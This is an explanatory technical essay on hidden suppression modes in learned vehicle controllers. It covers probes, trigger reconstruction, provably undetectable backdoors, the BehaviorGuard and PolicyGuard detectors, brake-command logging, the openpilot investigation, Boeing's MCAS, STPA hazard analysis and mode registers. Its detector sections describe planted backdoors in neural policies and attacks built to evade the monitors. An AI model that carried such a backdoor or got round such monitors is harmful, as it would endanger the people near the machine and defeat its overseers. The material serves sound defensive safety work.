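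A probe is a small model trained on labelled examples to predict some fact from a network's internal signals. Engineers must therefore already suspect a condition before they can train a probe for it. A probe for wet floors would work perfectly here, since $h_1$ equals the wetness. It would work just as well on the harmless two-neuron version, so its success shows only that the network carries the information. To test whether the network uses that information to suppress braking, engineers have to change a signal and see whether the braking changes. Setting $h_3$ to zero restores the braking, which identifies the cause.

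Trigger reconstruction requires less guesswork. An optimiser searches for the smallest change to the input that produces the same harmful output, such as no braking, in nearly every test scene. A small patch that works everywhere suggests a backdoor, but such patches can also cause robot models that nobody has tampered with to fail, so the method can raise false alarms. Like the search for triggers in *Plan2Cleanse*, it also needs the output to change as it adjusts the input, so that it can tell which adjustments help. In the example, it would get no such guidance from increasing the load until the third neuron switches on, because braking doesn't change before then.

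TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gave research teams collections of trained models, some with planted backdoors, and scored how well their software identified the models with backdoors. The teams could develop their detectors on labelled examples, so a good score is evidence that a detector can find backdoors like those in the examples. It is weaker evidence that the detector can find a new kind of attack or a condition that a network learned by accident.

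A buyer also has to consider how rare backdoors are. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 clean ones and, on average, 0.9 with a backdoor, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. An alarm would justify a closer search for the trigger, but it would be weak grounds for accusing the supplier.

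### Undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that no practical detector can find certain backdoors. Their two main results are about classifiers, which are models that choose between categories such as "brake" and "do not brake".

A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that nobody who can only query the model, with a realistic amount of computing, can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. With a second kind of backdoor, even buyers who can also see the weights and the training data cannot tell whether the model has one. The proof for this second kind covers only particular kinds of training, including random Fourier features, and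 relies on stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

Inspection can still be useful despite these results. They show that an attacker can create an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable, and they don't apply to conditions that a network learns by accident. The second result does not cover every way of training a deep network. The supplier also can't plant a backdoor in the way the theorem describes if the buyer trains the model and controls the random numbers used in training.

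The first result also excludes triggers that occur in ordinary operation. If a heavy load on a wet floor switched off the brakes on one trip in 10,000, anyone could probably detect the difference with 30,000 random queries. An undetectable trigger has to be a pattern that practically never occurs unless someone with the secret key computes it.

The theorem also does not rule out a proof of safety. If a verifier proves that a network brakes correctly for every input in the range, no backdoor can make it brake wrongly within that range. The theorem applies to efficient methods, and a full proof may take exponential time. The proofs for the two 270-neuron networks that passed took about 20 minutes each. A proof for a network large enough to hide a cryptographic signature check could take impractically long.

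## Detecting hidden modes in operation

Some hidden modes will pass every test and proof that engineers can practically carry out. Once the vehicle is in service, each trip is another chance to find them, as long as the vehicle records enough data to distinguish a hidden mode from ordinary driving. A simple log can expose modes in the code around the network. To detect modes inside the network, engineers need a statistical model of its normal behaviour, and detectors of this type raise many false alarms.

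### Logging both commands

The simplest detector records the proposed action, the executed action, the active mode and the software version at every control step. It reads the proposed action at the network's output and the executed action at the brakes, so the comparison covers all the code in between. It then works out what the brakes should have received according to the deployment specification, and raises a flag if

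$$
\left|\,a^{\text{exec}}_t - \hat{a}_t\,\right| > \delta
$$

Here $\hat{a}_t$ is the expected command and *δ* is a small tolerance. The expected command is the proposed action, adjusted for the documented effect of any active documented mode. For example, if a documented mode limits the warehouse vehicle's braking to 60 per cent when it carries glass, and the log shows that mode as active, then a proposed 80 per cent and an executed 60 per cent raise no flag.

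For the fallen box, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the log looks like this:

| Time (s) | Logged mode | Proposed brake (%) | Expected brake (%) | Executed brake (%) | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 | None | 40 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | None | 45 | 45 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | None | 50 | 50 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.4 | None | 60 | 60 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | None | 70 | 70 | 0 | Yes |
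| 0.6 | None | 80 | 80 | 80 | No |

The first withheld command raises a flag, even if the vehicle later stops with room to spare. The fleet would record a case about every five days. If three cases all involved a heavy load and a wet floor, engineers would have a good idea of the condition that triggers the hidden mode.

A programmer may have named an undocumented delay "brake hold" and made the software log it. A detector that accepted any named mode as an explanation would miss the delay, so the detector has to check each mode against the list in the specification.

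Both commands also need timestamps from the same clock. If the brake module's timestamps were half a second late, a vehicle without the delay would appear to have it. Even an error of one step would produce a false difference of 40 percentage points when braking began.

### What an event recorder should keep

At ten rows a second and 100 bytes a row, the log takes up 86 megabytes a day, so the operator can keep all of it. Camera and lidar data take far more space, but an event recorder can hold the last minute or so of sensor data and save it permanently when triggered. If only a crash triggers a save, the recorder will lose every case in which the brakes came on late but the vehicle still stopped in time. An unexplained difference between the commands should therefore also trigger a save.

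A short recording may not include the condition that triggers a hidden mode. For the Fiat timer described earlier, a one-minute recording would show the change in behaviour but not how long the engine had been running. The permanent log should include running time, load and other conditions that change slowly.

The record also has to survive repairs. In 2026 Honda recalled 635,808 vehicles because a calculation error could put the steering software into a failsafe mode that switched off power assistance on straight roads. The software was conventional, and a warning light told the driver when the mode began. According to Honda's filing, dealers or the supplier had deleted the error codes, so returned parts seemed sound (LaCapria, 2026, *Honda recalls 635,808 vehicles over software that can cut steering assist*). Honda received its first report in November 2021, but the supplier did not identify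 the failure until August 2025.

Waymo's recall over school buses shows the value of recording the software version. Waymo said it had finished updating its affected robotaxis in November 2025 so that they would not pass buses with flashing red lights. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says most of the violations happened after that date. NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate and has yet to determine the causes. A record of the version in each car at the time of each violation would show whether the car had the update when it passed the bus.

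In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA requires manufacturers of automated vehicles and driver assistance equipment to report certain crashes. The quality of these reports depends on the vehicle's records. When NHTSA charts crashes of automated vehicles by which system was engaged before the crash, it leaves out those whose reports list the system as unknown. Reports can also arrive late. AP's *Tesla Under Investigation After Delays in Reporting Self-Driving Crashes* describes reports that Tesla filed several months after crashes instead of within five days. Tesla blamed the delays on "an issue with data collection".

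### BehaviorGuard

If the network itself withholds the braking, the proposed and executed commands are both zero, so the log shows no discrepancy. A safety filter might still expose the mode by overriding the network, which would make the two commands differ. Without a filter, the detector needs a baseline for the network's normal behaviour. Two detectors published in 2026 learn this baseline from past behaviour, although their developers designed them to detect planted backdoors rather than accidental modes.

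BehaviorGuard, from Yu and colleagues, looks only at the probabilities that a policy gives to its possible actions. Engineers first record clean runs, without the trigger, and calculate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action *k*. During operation, the detector calculates a drift score at each step:

$$
\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2
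$$

Here $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action *k*, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To judge a whole run, the software combines the average score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds that of 95 per cent of clean runs.

The method can also intervene during a run. It marks any step whose drift score exceeds that of 95 per cent of clean steps. After five marked steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action half the time with a reference action, such as the policy's most common action at that point in clean runs.

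Yu and colleagues tested the detector on four Atari games, three contests between simulated bodies and two team-learning algorithms. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.90 on all four Atari games and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the contests. When the alarm was set to go off in 1 per cent of clean contests, the detector caught 88 to 92 per cent of triggered ones if it also measured how quickly the distribution of scores changed, and 45 to 52 per cent if it did not.

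The interventions also worked well in these tests. In Breakout, they raised the triggered policy's average score from 33 to 518, above its normal level. They increased the time needed to run 1,000 episodes from 13.8 to 16.2 minutes.

The method is less promising for suppressed braking, because the drift score ignores what is in front of the vehicle. Suppose that a network chooses between continuing and braking, that it should brake in 2 per cent of steps, and that in clean runs it gives the right choice a probability of 0.99:

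| Situation | Probability of continuing | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path, vehicle continues | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Box ahead, vehicle brakes correctly | 0.01 | 49 |
| Box ahead, network suppresses braking | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The detector would flag the correct braking and miss the suppression. After five steps of correct braking, it might replace the braking command with "continue", which would make the defence a suppression mode. The whole-run score could still reveal a planted backdoor, because backdoored policies tend to behave slightly differently even without the trigger. But this requires a clean policy for comparison, and a buyer who has only the suspect policy would treat its small shifts as normal.

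Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector depends on clean baselines, which may need recalibration after a policy update or a change of conditions. They leave the problem of detecting attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

### PolicyGuard

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, consider the situation and the action together, so braking that fails to happen in front of a box can count as unusual. Their detector needs no access to the network's weights or action probabilities. It works in four stages:

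1. Engineers run the suspect policy for 20,000 episodes in an environment without triggers.
2. A second network converts each step, together with the steps before it, into a point in an abstract space. Similar histories produce nearby points.
3. Engineers fit a Gaussian process to these points. This is a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, which measures how uncertain it is. The model learns to predict the final reward, but the detector uses only the variance.
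4. In operation, the detector calculates the variance for each new step and treats a high value as a sign of a backdoor.

For a single reference point, and ignoring the uncertainty of the fit itself, the variance is

$$
U = 1 - e^{-d^2/\gamma^2}
$$

where *d* is the distance from the new step to the reference point and *γ* sets how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of 0.1*γ* the variance is 0.01, and at 2*γ* it is 0.98. The full model uses many reference points.

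The model takes complete episodes as input, but a detector in operation has to work before the episode ends. Guo and Huang therefore join the steps observed so far to the endings of recorded episodes, calculate the variance for each combination, and average the middle half of the results. Using fewer than 64 recorded endings made detection worse.

PolicyGuard's average AUC across seven games was 0.856 for triggers in the image and 0.859 for triggers that an opponent performs. It did slightly better, at 0.868 and 0.878, when the backdoor was an ordinary "if" statement that switched to a separate failing policy. Several older defences dropped to about 0.5 on these hard-coded backdoors. PolicyGuard could therefore be useful when a supplier delivers the network and its surrounding code as a sealed unit whose internal commands the buyer cannot log.

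The detector caught 75 per cent of triggered steps in Pong and 80 per cent in Breakout against a recent attack called Q-Inception, and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of clean steps. Guo and Huang also tried attacks designed to evade it. In two contests, the attackers could not plant the disguised backdoor without poisoning more than 40 per cent of the training, which damaged the policy's normal play and made the triggered steps stand out again.

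All these tests used simulators, and the method assumes that the clean environment resembles the real one. A mode that occurs in ordinary operation may also appear in the clean data. If the warehouse network suppresses braking on one trip in 10,000, the 20,000 training episodes would include about two cases, which the model would learn as normal. Excluding wet floors from the training data would avoid that, but then the detector would probably flag healthy driving on wet floors too.

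### False alarms and time to act

A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 in a day of continuous operation. A false alarm rate of 10 per cent would produce 86,400 false alarms a day, or one a second. Limiting them to one a day would require a rate of about 0.0001 per cent.

Combining several steps helps, but takes time. Guo and Huang tested only the first four steps after a trigger, because their backdoored agents needed at least seven harmful steps to fail in the Atari games and ten in the contests. The next table applies their Q-Inception results to the warehouse vehicle, taking a detection rate of 77.5 per cent per step and assuming that errors are independent:

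| Flags needed in the last four decisions | Chance of catching the mode by its fourth step | Clean decisions a day that cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 297,000 |
| 2 | 96% | 45,200 |
| 3 | 78% | 3,200 |
| 4 | 36% | 86 |

Repeated errors make strict rules less effective, including BehaviorGuard's rule of five marked steps in a row, just as they do persistence filters. If 5 per cent of clean steps were over the limit, BehaviorGuard would falsely intervene about once every four days if errors were independent, but about 3,500 times a day if each error had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

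The warehouse mode withholds only five commands. If a fallback controller waits for four flags, it can correct only the last one and recover 0.2 metres of the extra metre. Acting on the first flag would recover 0.8 metres, but the vehicle would also brake unnecessarily about once a second. BehaviorGuard's fifth mark would come with the last withheld command. On these figures, neither detector could safely control the brakes.

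Detectors could still help engineers choose which recordings to review. If a whole-trip detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of trips, a fleet making 2,000 trips a day would have 20 false alarms a day. With one real case every five days, there would be about 100 false alarms for each real case, but a small team could check them.

The log of proposed and executed actions is much better suited to triggering automatic intervention when the mode is in the surrounding code. It triggers an alarm at the first withheld command, and false alarms should be rare if the clocks are synchronized. The fallback would need its own connection to the brakes, because the same code could otherwise delay its command too.

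### The openpilot investigation

comma.ai sells a device that drivers add to cars they already own. It runs openpilot, open-source software that controls adaptive cruise control and lane centring. On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, covering about 30,000 devices. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that five cars running openpilot hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four of the five injured 11 others.

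NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The regulator has not found that an undocumented mode caused the crashes, or that a learned component was at fault. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (24 September 2026) reported that the investigation was preliminary, with no decision yet on a design fault or recall. comma.ai also warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control, so the limitation was at least partly documented.

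Investigators first have to establish what was running. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", which may not mean all five. Some may also have involved modified software. In February 2026 a Toyota RAV4 in Louisiana hit an empty police car with its emergency lights on, killing two back-seat passengers. Infobae reports that the device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by a third party. comma.ai's crash report, as Lambert quotes it, says only that the device "appears to have been running" third-party software.

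A complete log of the seconds before each impact would narrow the search:

| What the log shows | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Device on but not engaged | The driver's control of the car |
| Device engaged, braking proposed but not executed | Code after the network, or the connection to the car's brakes |
| Device engaged, no braking proposed | The network, its sensors or its inputs |

If the log showed that the software had not proposed braking, investigators would still have to find out whether it had failed to detect the vehicle or had detected it and not responded. They could investigate this by replaying the recorded scene through the same software and changing one condition at a time.

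To replay a crash, investigators need to know exactly which software the car was running. A version number is not enough for open-source software, because anyone can change the code without changing the number. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the code and the network's weights, would change if either did. If investigators replayed the Louisiana crash on the official version of openpilot, they would be testing different software from what the car was reportedly running.

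## Recording modes in specifications, manuals and safety cases

An investigator can use logs to reconstruct a hidden mode after a crash, but the people who rely on the machine need to know about it beforehand. Boeing told most 737 MAX pilots only after the first of two fatal crashes that software could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional code with no learned part.

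### How MCAS left the manuals

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than the earlier 737 NG and mounted them farther forward and higher, which made the nose pitch up in certain manoeuvres. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, the flight control software MCAS brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. False readings made it repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

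In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the omission to a 2013 meeting. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to the plan.

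Training was expensive for Boeing's customers, so Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need no more than "Level B" training for the new one. According to the statement of facts in a 2021 agreement between Boeing and the US Department of Justice, pilots could complete Level B on a tablet in a matter of hours, while Level D generally required a full-flight simulator.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS. A few hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, saying that the system operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. But the redesign had extended MCAS's operating range, previously about Mach 0.6 to 0.8, down to Mach 0.2, which includes speeds around take-off and landing. The House Committee found no evidence showing whether the technical pilot who sent the request knew this.

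Boeing disclosed the wider range to the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's airworthiness, but not to the separate group that set pilot training. In November 2016 one of Boeing's technical pilots came across the change in a simulator. A week later he proposed deleting MCAS from the training group's report, again because it was outside normal flight. Boeing admitted in its 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice that he and a colleague had deceived the group. It repeated the admission in the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), under which prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charge. The company's admissions are not verdicts on the two employees.

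Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators and customers as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave them information. But before the first crash, different people knew very different things:

| Who | What they knew about MCAS |
|---|---|
| FAA airworthiness staff | That it existed and worked across the wider speed range |
| FAA training group | That it worked only in one high-speed manoeuvre, which was out of date |
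| Southwest Airlines | Its existence and purpose, from a presentation two years before the redesign |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | That it existed, but not that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| Most 737 MAX pilots | Nothing |

### What the pilots could not know

Indonesia's accident investigators pointed out that a crew who did not know about MCAS could mistake it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. The crew also could not know that MCAS might start again after they had countered it. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

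Boeing's safety assessment depended on how quickly pilots reacted. In simulator tests in 2012, one pilot took about four seconds to respond to an unintended activation, while another took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. Boeing rated the failure as hazardous, one level below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would be trained to recognise a runaway stabiliser. It then deleted the function that could cause one from their manual. The House Committee found no sign that Boeing had given the FAA the ten-second result.

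Better documentation alone might not have prevented both crashes. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, but the system still relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

The 737 MAX had a second undocumented mode, which suppressed the alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, which the airline had no reason to connect with the alert. As a result, it was inoperative on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing knew about the error by August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but the manual it produced for Lion Air in August 2018 still described a working alert.

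### Asking how each command could go wrong

Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS because they had designed it. If nobody has noticed a mode, a structured hazard analysis can prompt someone to look for it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe the four steps of one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA):

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a constraint.
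2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask whether a hazard could arise if it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, too long or stopped too early.
4. Work out what could cause each of these failures, and change the design.

For the warehouse vehicle, the loss is an injured worker, and the hazard is that the vehicle is too close to something to stop. The third and fourth steps for the brake command might look like this:

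| What if braking is… | Result | Possible causes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The vehicle hits the obstacle | The network proposes none, or code blocks it |
| Given when not needed | A vehicle behind runs into it, or the load slides | False detection, or a filter set too cautiously |
| Too late | The vehicle travels a metre farther for each half-second | A timer, a persistence filter or a slow network |
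| Stopped too soon | The vehicle rolls on towards the obstacle | A filter that hands back control too early |
| Applied too long | The vehicle blocks an aisle | A fallback with no working exit condition |

Once the engineers ask what could make braking late, someone has to read the code between the network and the brakes and will find the half-second timer there, even if no one suspects wet floors. Hong and colleagues' examples of unsafe control actions include a similar mode, an output check that suppresses correct answers.

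STPA also treats people as controllers. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, says accidents often occur when a controller's process model, its picture of what it controls, is incorrect. The warehouse operator who spaces vehicles using the manual's stopping distance has an incorrect process model, as did pilots who had never heard of MCAS. An analyst can therefore ask what each person believes the machine will do and compare the answers with the code. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that STPA works both early in design and on systems already in use.

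If the control diagram shows an arrow straight from the network to the brakes, analysts will not ask about the code in between. If the delay is in the network's weights, the analysis will list "network brakes late" as a possible failure but cannot identify the wet floor as the trigger. The analysis can still prompt testers to write the timing requirement that a falsification tool needs to find the delay.

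The list of possible failures can also become unmanageable. Hong and colleagues used a language model to help analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 1,159 hazards, merged them into 50, and designed controls for three. The exercise shows that a language model can make hazards easier to list, but not how many important ones were missing from the list or how well the approach would work for a vehicle.

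Engineers can identify a hazard and still misjudge it. Boeing's hazard assessment considered unintended MCAS activation, but the NTSB found that Boeing had not evaluated all the other alerts that could accompany the failure. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. An STPA table would be just as unreliable if engineers filled it in without testing their assumptions.

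### A register of modes

A mode register is a single list of every known override and suppression mode, kept under the same version control as the software. The four parts of a mode (guard, effect, duration and exit) describe what it does. A useful entry also needs five other fields, which cover its place among other modes and who is responsible for it. The entry below is for the brake delay, with illustrative figures:

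| Field | Warehouse vehicle's entry |
|---|---|
| Guard condition | Load of 900 kg or more, wet floor, and brake command rising from zero |
| Effect | Sets the executed brake command to zero |
| Duration | 0.5 seconds |
| Priority | Acts last, so it also delays braking by the safety filter |
| Exit | Timer ends; cannot start again until the brake command returns to zero |
| Audience | Site operator, maintenance staff, retraining team, safety assessor |
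| Evidence | Code review; 20 test runs with a soft dummy on a wet floor, all delayed |
| Log signal | "Brake hold" flag, with proposed and executed commands |
| Owner | Head of brake software, who must approve any change |

The vehicle's safety filter is set to override the network 1.6 metres from an obstacle. That is already too late on a wet floor, and the delay adds another metre to the distance the filter needs. Filling in the priority field exposes this problem, which an engineer could easily miss by reading the descriptions of the filter and the delay separately.

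As on the 737 MAX, the exit field matters because a delay described only as "lasts half a second" could happen once or restart every time it ends.

A learned mode is harder to record because its exact guard may be unknown. Engineers can list the conditions in which they have seen the mode and the range they have tested, and state that they have not found the exact boundary. For example, an operator who reads "late braking seen at 950 and 1,000 kg on wet floors, not at 600 kg; nothing tested in between" would know to treat everything above 600 kg as affected. If a verifier has found thousands of unsafe regions, the entry can cite a file that lists them and give a simpler, wider limit for people to use.

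A register's usefulness also depends on the process for changing it. If MCAS had had an entry, the redesign would have changed its guard from "Mach 0.6 to 0.8" to "Mach 0.2 to 0.8". Under a rule that every listed audience must receive changes, the FAA's training group would have received the new range. A company set on withholding the change could still have left that group off the list.

### Bypasses in process plants

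Process plants already keep records of a similar suppression. A chemical plant's safety system may close a valve when the pressure gets too high. To test or repair the pressure sensor, technicians put it in bypass, which can stop the system from closing the valve. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, treats a bypass as a temporary loss of protection. It calls for authorisation, limits on how long the plant may run in bypass, other safeguards during that time, and a log of bypasses.

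A bypass log records each time someone suppresses a safety function, and a mode register lists what the machine can do by itself. Plant staff would know when a bypass began because a person started it. No one starts the warehouse delay, so it would never appear in a bypass log.

The warehouse could still borrow the idea of a compensating safeguard by limiting heavily loaded vehicles to 1 m/s on wet floors until engineers remove the delay. A delayed vehicle would then need 1.2 metres to stop, compared with 3.4 metres at 2 m/s. The speed limit is itself a mode, so it needs its own entry, including who will remove it once the delay is gone.

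### What the rules require

Most documentation rules and standards are better suited to modes a developer knows about than to conditions a network has learned without anyone noticing.

The EU's AI Act will require documentation for systems it classes as high-risk once those provisions take effect. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's design choices, limitations, foreseeable sources of risk, and changes during its lifetime. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must cover the system's limitations and known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limitations and override or stop it. A provider that programmed a brake delay and left it out of the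 documentation and instructions would very probably breach Articles 11 and 13. If the network had learned the delay, whether there was a breach would depend on whether the provider could have foreseen it. Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own EU legislation, so these articles do not apply to them directly.

In its guidance on machine learning in aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the conditions in which the learned part will operate and to show that the training data covers them. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, developers should set safety requirements for the AI component and argue that it meets them. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case. Following these documents is generally voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it. An unlisted delay would leave a gap in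 the evidence under any of them, but would not by itself break the law.

Aircraft certification is stricter about departures from an approved design. When the sensor alert on the 737 MAX turned out not to work, the FAA's acting head told the House Committee that safety rules had not required the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every 737 MAX Boeing built. Under such a rule, regulators can deal with a suppression mode without first proving that it is dangerous, but only if the approved design describes the response that the mode suppresses.

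US rules for testing automated vehicles are much weaker. After the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software withheld braking for a second, NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require every company testing such vehicles on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the applications before granting permits. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

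NHTSA declined in March 2020, replying that developers had no agreed way to evaluate the information from a safety perspective and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest approach (NHTSA, 2020). Its guidance lists 12 safety elements for a self-assessment, including how the vehicle detects and responds to objects, its safe fallback, and data recording. A company could leave a suppression mode out of its assessment, or publish no assessment, without breaching this guidance.

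NHTSA had a point about evaluation, because an assessor can't judge much from a general statement about "safe fallback". A mode register would be easier to evaluate, since an assessor can check each entry against the code or a test. The NTSB did not recommend one either. Uber could have submitted a plan for monitoring its operators without mentioning the one-second delay, although an expert reviewer might have asked about it.

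| Rule or guidance | Would omitting a coded delay breach it? | Would omitting an unnoticed learned delay? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Very probably | Only if the provider could have foreseen it |
| EASA guidance, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | It would leave a gap in the evidence | It would, if tests should have found it |
| FAA-approved aircraft design | Yes, if it disables an approved function | Yes, on the same condition |
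| NHTSA's voluntary self-assessment (2020) | No | No |

The verdicts in the table are interpretations, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a suppression mode in a learned controller.

### Arguing that every mode is known

A safety case for the warehouse vehicle might claim that its register is complete. The argument would need four premises:

1. Every command to the brakes passes through a listed component.
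2. Engineers have found every rule in those components that can change a command.
3. The network has no unlisted condition that suppresses braking in normal operation.
4. Nothing has changed since the engineers checked.

Engineers can support the first two claims by inspecting the wiring and code and comparing proposed commands with executed ones. Software hashes support the fourth, provided they cover settings as well as code. The third is the weakest because it is a claim that something is absent from a network too complex to read. Engineers can prove it for small networks and stated ranges, but for larger networks they mostly have to rely on tests.

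Suppose the network has 100 learned conditions, each of which delays braking on one trip in a million. Together they affect one trip in 10,000. In 30,000 test trips with an obstacle on every trip, testers would expect to see about three late stops, probably with three different causes. They might fix all three, add them to the register and declare the register complete when 97 conditions had not yet been found.

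The test results do contain a warning. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next trip will reveal a mode nobody has seen before:

$$
P_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{n_1}{n}
$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of modes that testers saw exactly once, and *n* is the number of trips. Testers saw three modes once each in 30,000 trips, so the estimate is one in 10,000, which is very close to the true figure for the remaining 97. If they had instead seen one mode three times and no others, the estimate would be zero, which would be more encouraging, though three sightings are too few to prove much.

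The estimate assumes that trips are independent and that the vehicle will operate in the same conditions as the tests. It doesn't cover a planted trigger that never occurs in testing. An honest safety case would therefore make narrower claims, for example that unlisted modes probably delay braking on about one trip in 10,000 under the tested conditions, that a separate filter limits the harm, and that the log will flag late braking for review. Evidence could contradict each of these claims, unlike the claim that "all modes are known".

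A record that someone completed each step of an approved process is weak evidence for any of the four premises unless it also shows what they checked. A developer might instead argue that the vehicle is safe because its engineers followed the process. When committee staff put this reasoning to the 737 MAX's former chief project engineer, he replied that defining, delivering and certifying the aircraft had determined that it was safe, but he had approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor.

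### How much to tell, and whom

With full disclosure, a pilot or vehicle operator may receive hundreds of entries and not remember the important ones. Boeing's chief executive at the time made this argument when Congress asked why the training manual had left out MCAS, saying the company did not want to "add more information than what is useful for the pilots".

The House Committee replied that this did not match the 2013 minutes, which were about the cost of certification and training. The mismatch is a good reason to doubt Boeing's motive, but it does not refute the overload argument. The stronger reply is that a pilot needed only a few facts about MCAS, which would fit in a short paragraph: it could push the nose down in manual flight, a bad sensor could set it off, it could start again, and a switch would stop it. Boeing later accepted that pilots wanted more information and said it would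 add that information to the manuals.

Security is a better reason for withholding some details. If a supplier has planted a backdoor, publishing the exact trigger before a fix is ready could help others use it. The operator can still receive a warning and a temporary limit on use. But secrecy about the brake delay would protect almost nobody, because the fleet routinely carries heavy loads on wet floors and an attacker could discover the effect by watching the vehicles.

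Trade secrets also rarely justify hiding what a mode does. The operator needs a stopping distance, which reveals little about how the network works, and a regulator can examine the code in confidence. In the Volkswagen case, Bosch's customers had the documentation but regulators did not, which shows the danger of letting commercial relationships decide who is told.

Most of these objections lose their force if different readers get different amounts of detail:

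| Reader | What they need to know about the brake delay |
|---|---|
| Floor workers | Keep at least 4 metres in front of a loaded vehicle when the floor is wet |
| Site operator | The conditions, the 3.4-metre stopping distance and the temporary speed limit |
| Retraining team | The exact guard, the log signal and a warning not to imitate delayed braking |
| Regulator or safety assessor | The whole entry, with code and test results, in confidence |

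This approach risks giving readers descriptions that don't match. Boeing also gave different readers different amounts of detail, and the FAA's training group worked from an older description of MCAS than the airworthiness staff did. Neither group was responsible for noticing the difference. Every version should therefore come from the same register entry and carry that entry's version number, so that readers can check whether theirs match.

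Someone also has to decide what information each reader doesn't need. A manufacturer has a financial interest in shorter manuals and cheaper training, and the employee who approved Boeing's plan on behalf of the FAA was paid by Boeing. An assessor from outside the company would be better placed to approve each omission, and should record the reason in the entry. If the recorded reason had been "outside normal flight", for example, someone could have checked it again when the speed range changed.
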